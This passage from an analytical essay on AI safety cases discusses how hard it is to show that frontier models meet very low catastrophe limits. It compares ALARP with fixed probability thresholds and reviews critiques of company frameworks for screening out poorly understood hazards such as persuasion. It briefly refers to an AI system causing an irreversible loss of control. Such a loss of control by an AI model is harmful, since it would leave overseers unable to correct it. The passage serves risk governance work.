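A very low limit also requires very high confidence. If a reviewer is 95% sure that a model meets Buhl and colleagues' sample limit of 1 in 10 million a year, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright's worst-case bound on the risk is 500,000 times the limit. Even if separate evidence showed that the risk could not exceed 1 in 1,000, the bound would still be about 500 times the limit. Operating the model could not realistically confirm the limit either, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million catastrophe-free years.

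Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, in which case even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. A reviewer could then no longer tell a good safeguard from a poor one. They turn instead to the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test, which gives a developer a reason to keep improving safety. Clymer and colleagues would set a separate, very low probability limit for the worst outcomes, which gives a regulator a reason to refuse approval if a system exceeds it.

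The possibility of irreversible harm supports the strict rule, because closing a hazard after the harm occurs may be impossible. It also weakens the case for provisional acceptance and for carrying a substantial doubt into operation. However, applying the strict rule does not produce the missing evidence. AISI wrote in 2024 that models then lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control, so capability tests were enough. It added that nobody could yet build a full safety case for much more advanced models. Barrett and colleagues (2026) expect that arguments from inability will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and they know of no safety case that could replace those arguments by showing that a model is aligned.

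### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues accuse AI companies of acting as though the risks they have listed were all the risks that matter. They argue that "We have addressed all the pathways we know of" is a defensible claim, but that companies need the stronger claim that they have addressed all the important ones. The essay does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. It covers five company frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

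Their best example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which recognised that highly persuasive models could be a risk but left them out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues would accept screening out a hazard if there were an argument that its risk is below a stated figure. Anthropic could not support such a figure without understanding the capability better, so by engineering standards the hazard was unresolved and Anthropic had no grounds for screening it out.

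They want companies to estimate the total risk, including from hazards nobody has thought of, even if part of the estimate is a guess. A guess about unknown hazards would be poor evidence that a model meets a limit, but it could still improve decisions. If a company put the risk from its listed hazards at 1 in 100,000 and the risk from everything else at 1 in 1,000, further work that affected only the listed hazards could reduce the total by no more than about 1%. The company would have a clear reason to search for new hazards, or to add controls that work against hazards it has not found.

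Collman and colleagues also suspect that an honest estimate would show too much risk for the companies to continue. The gaps in the frameworks do not establish that, because a missing safety argument is not evidence of how large the risk is.
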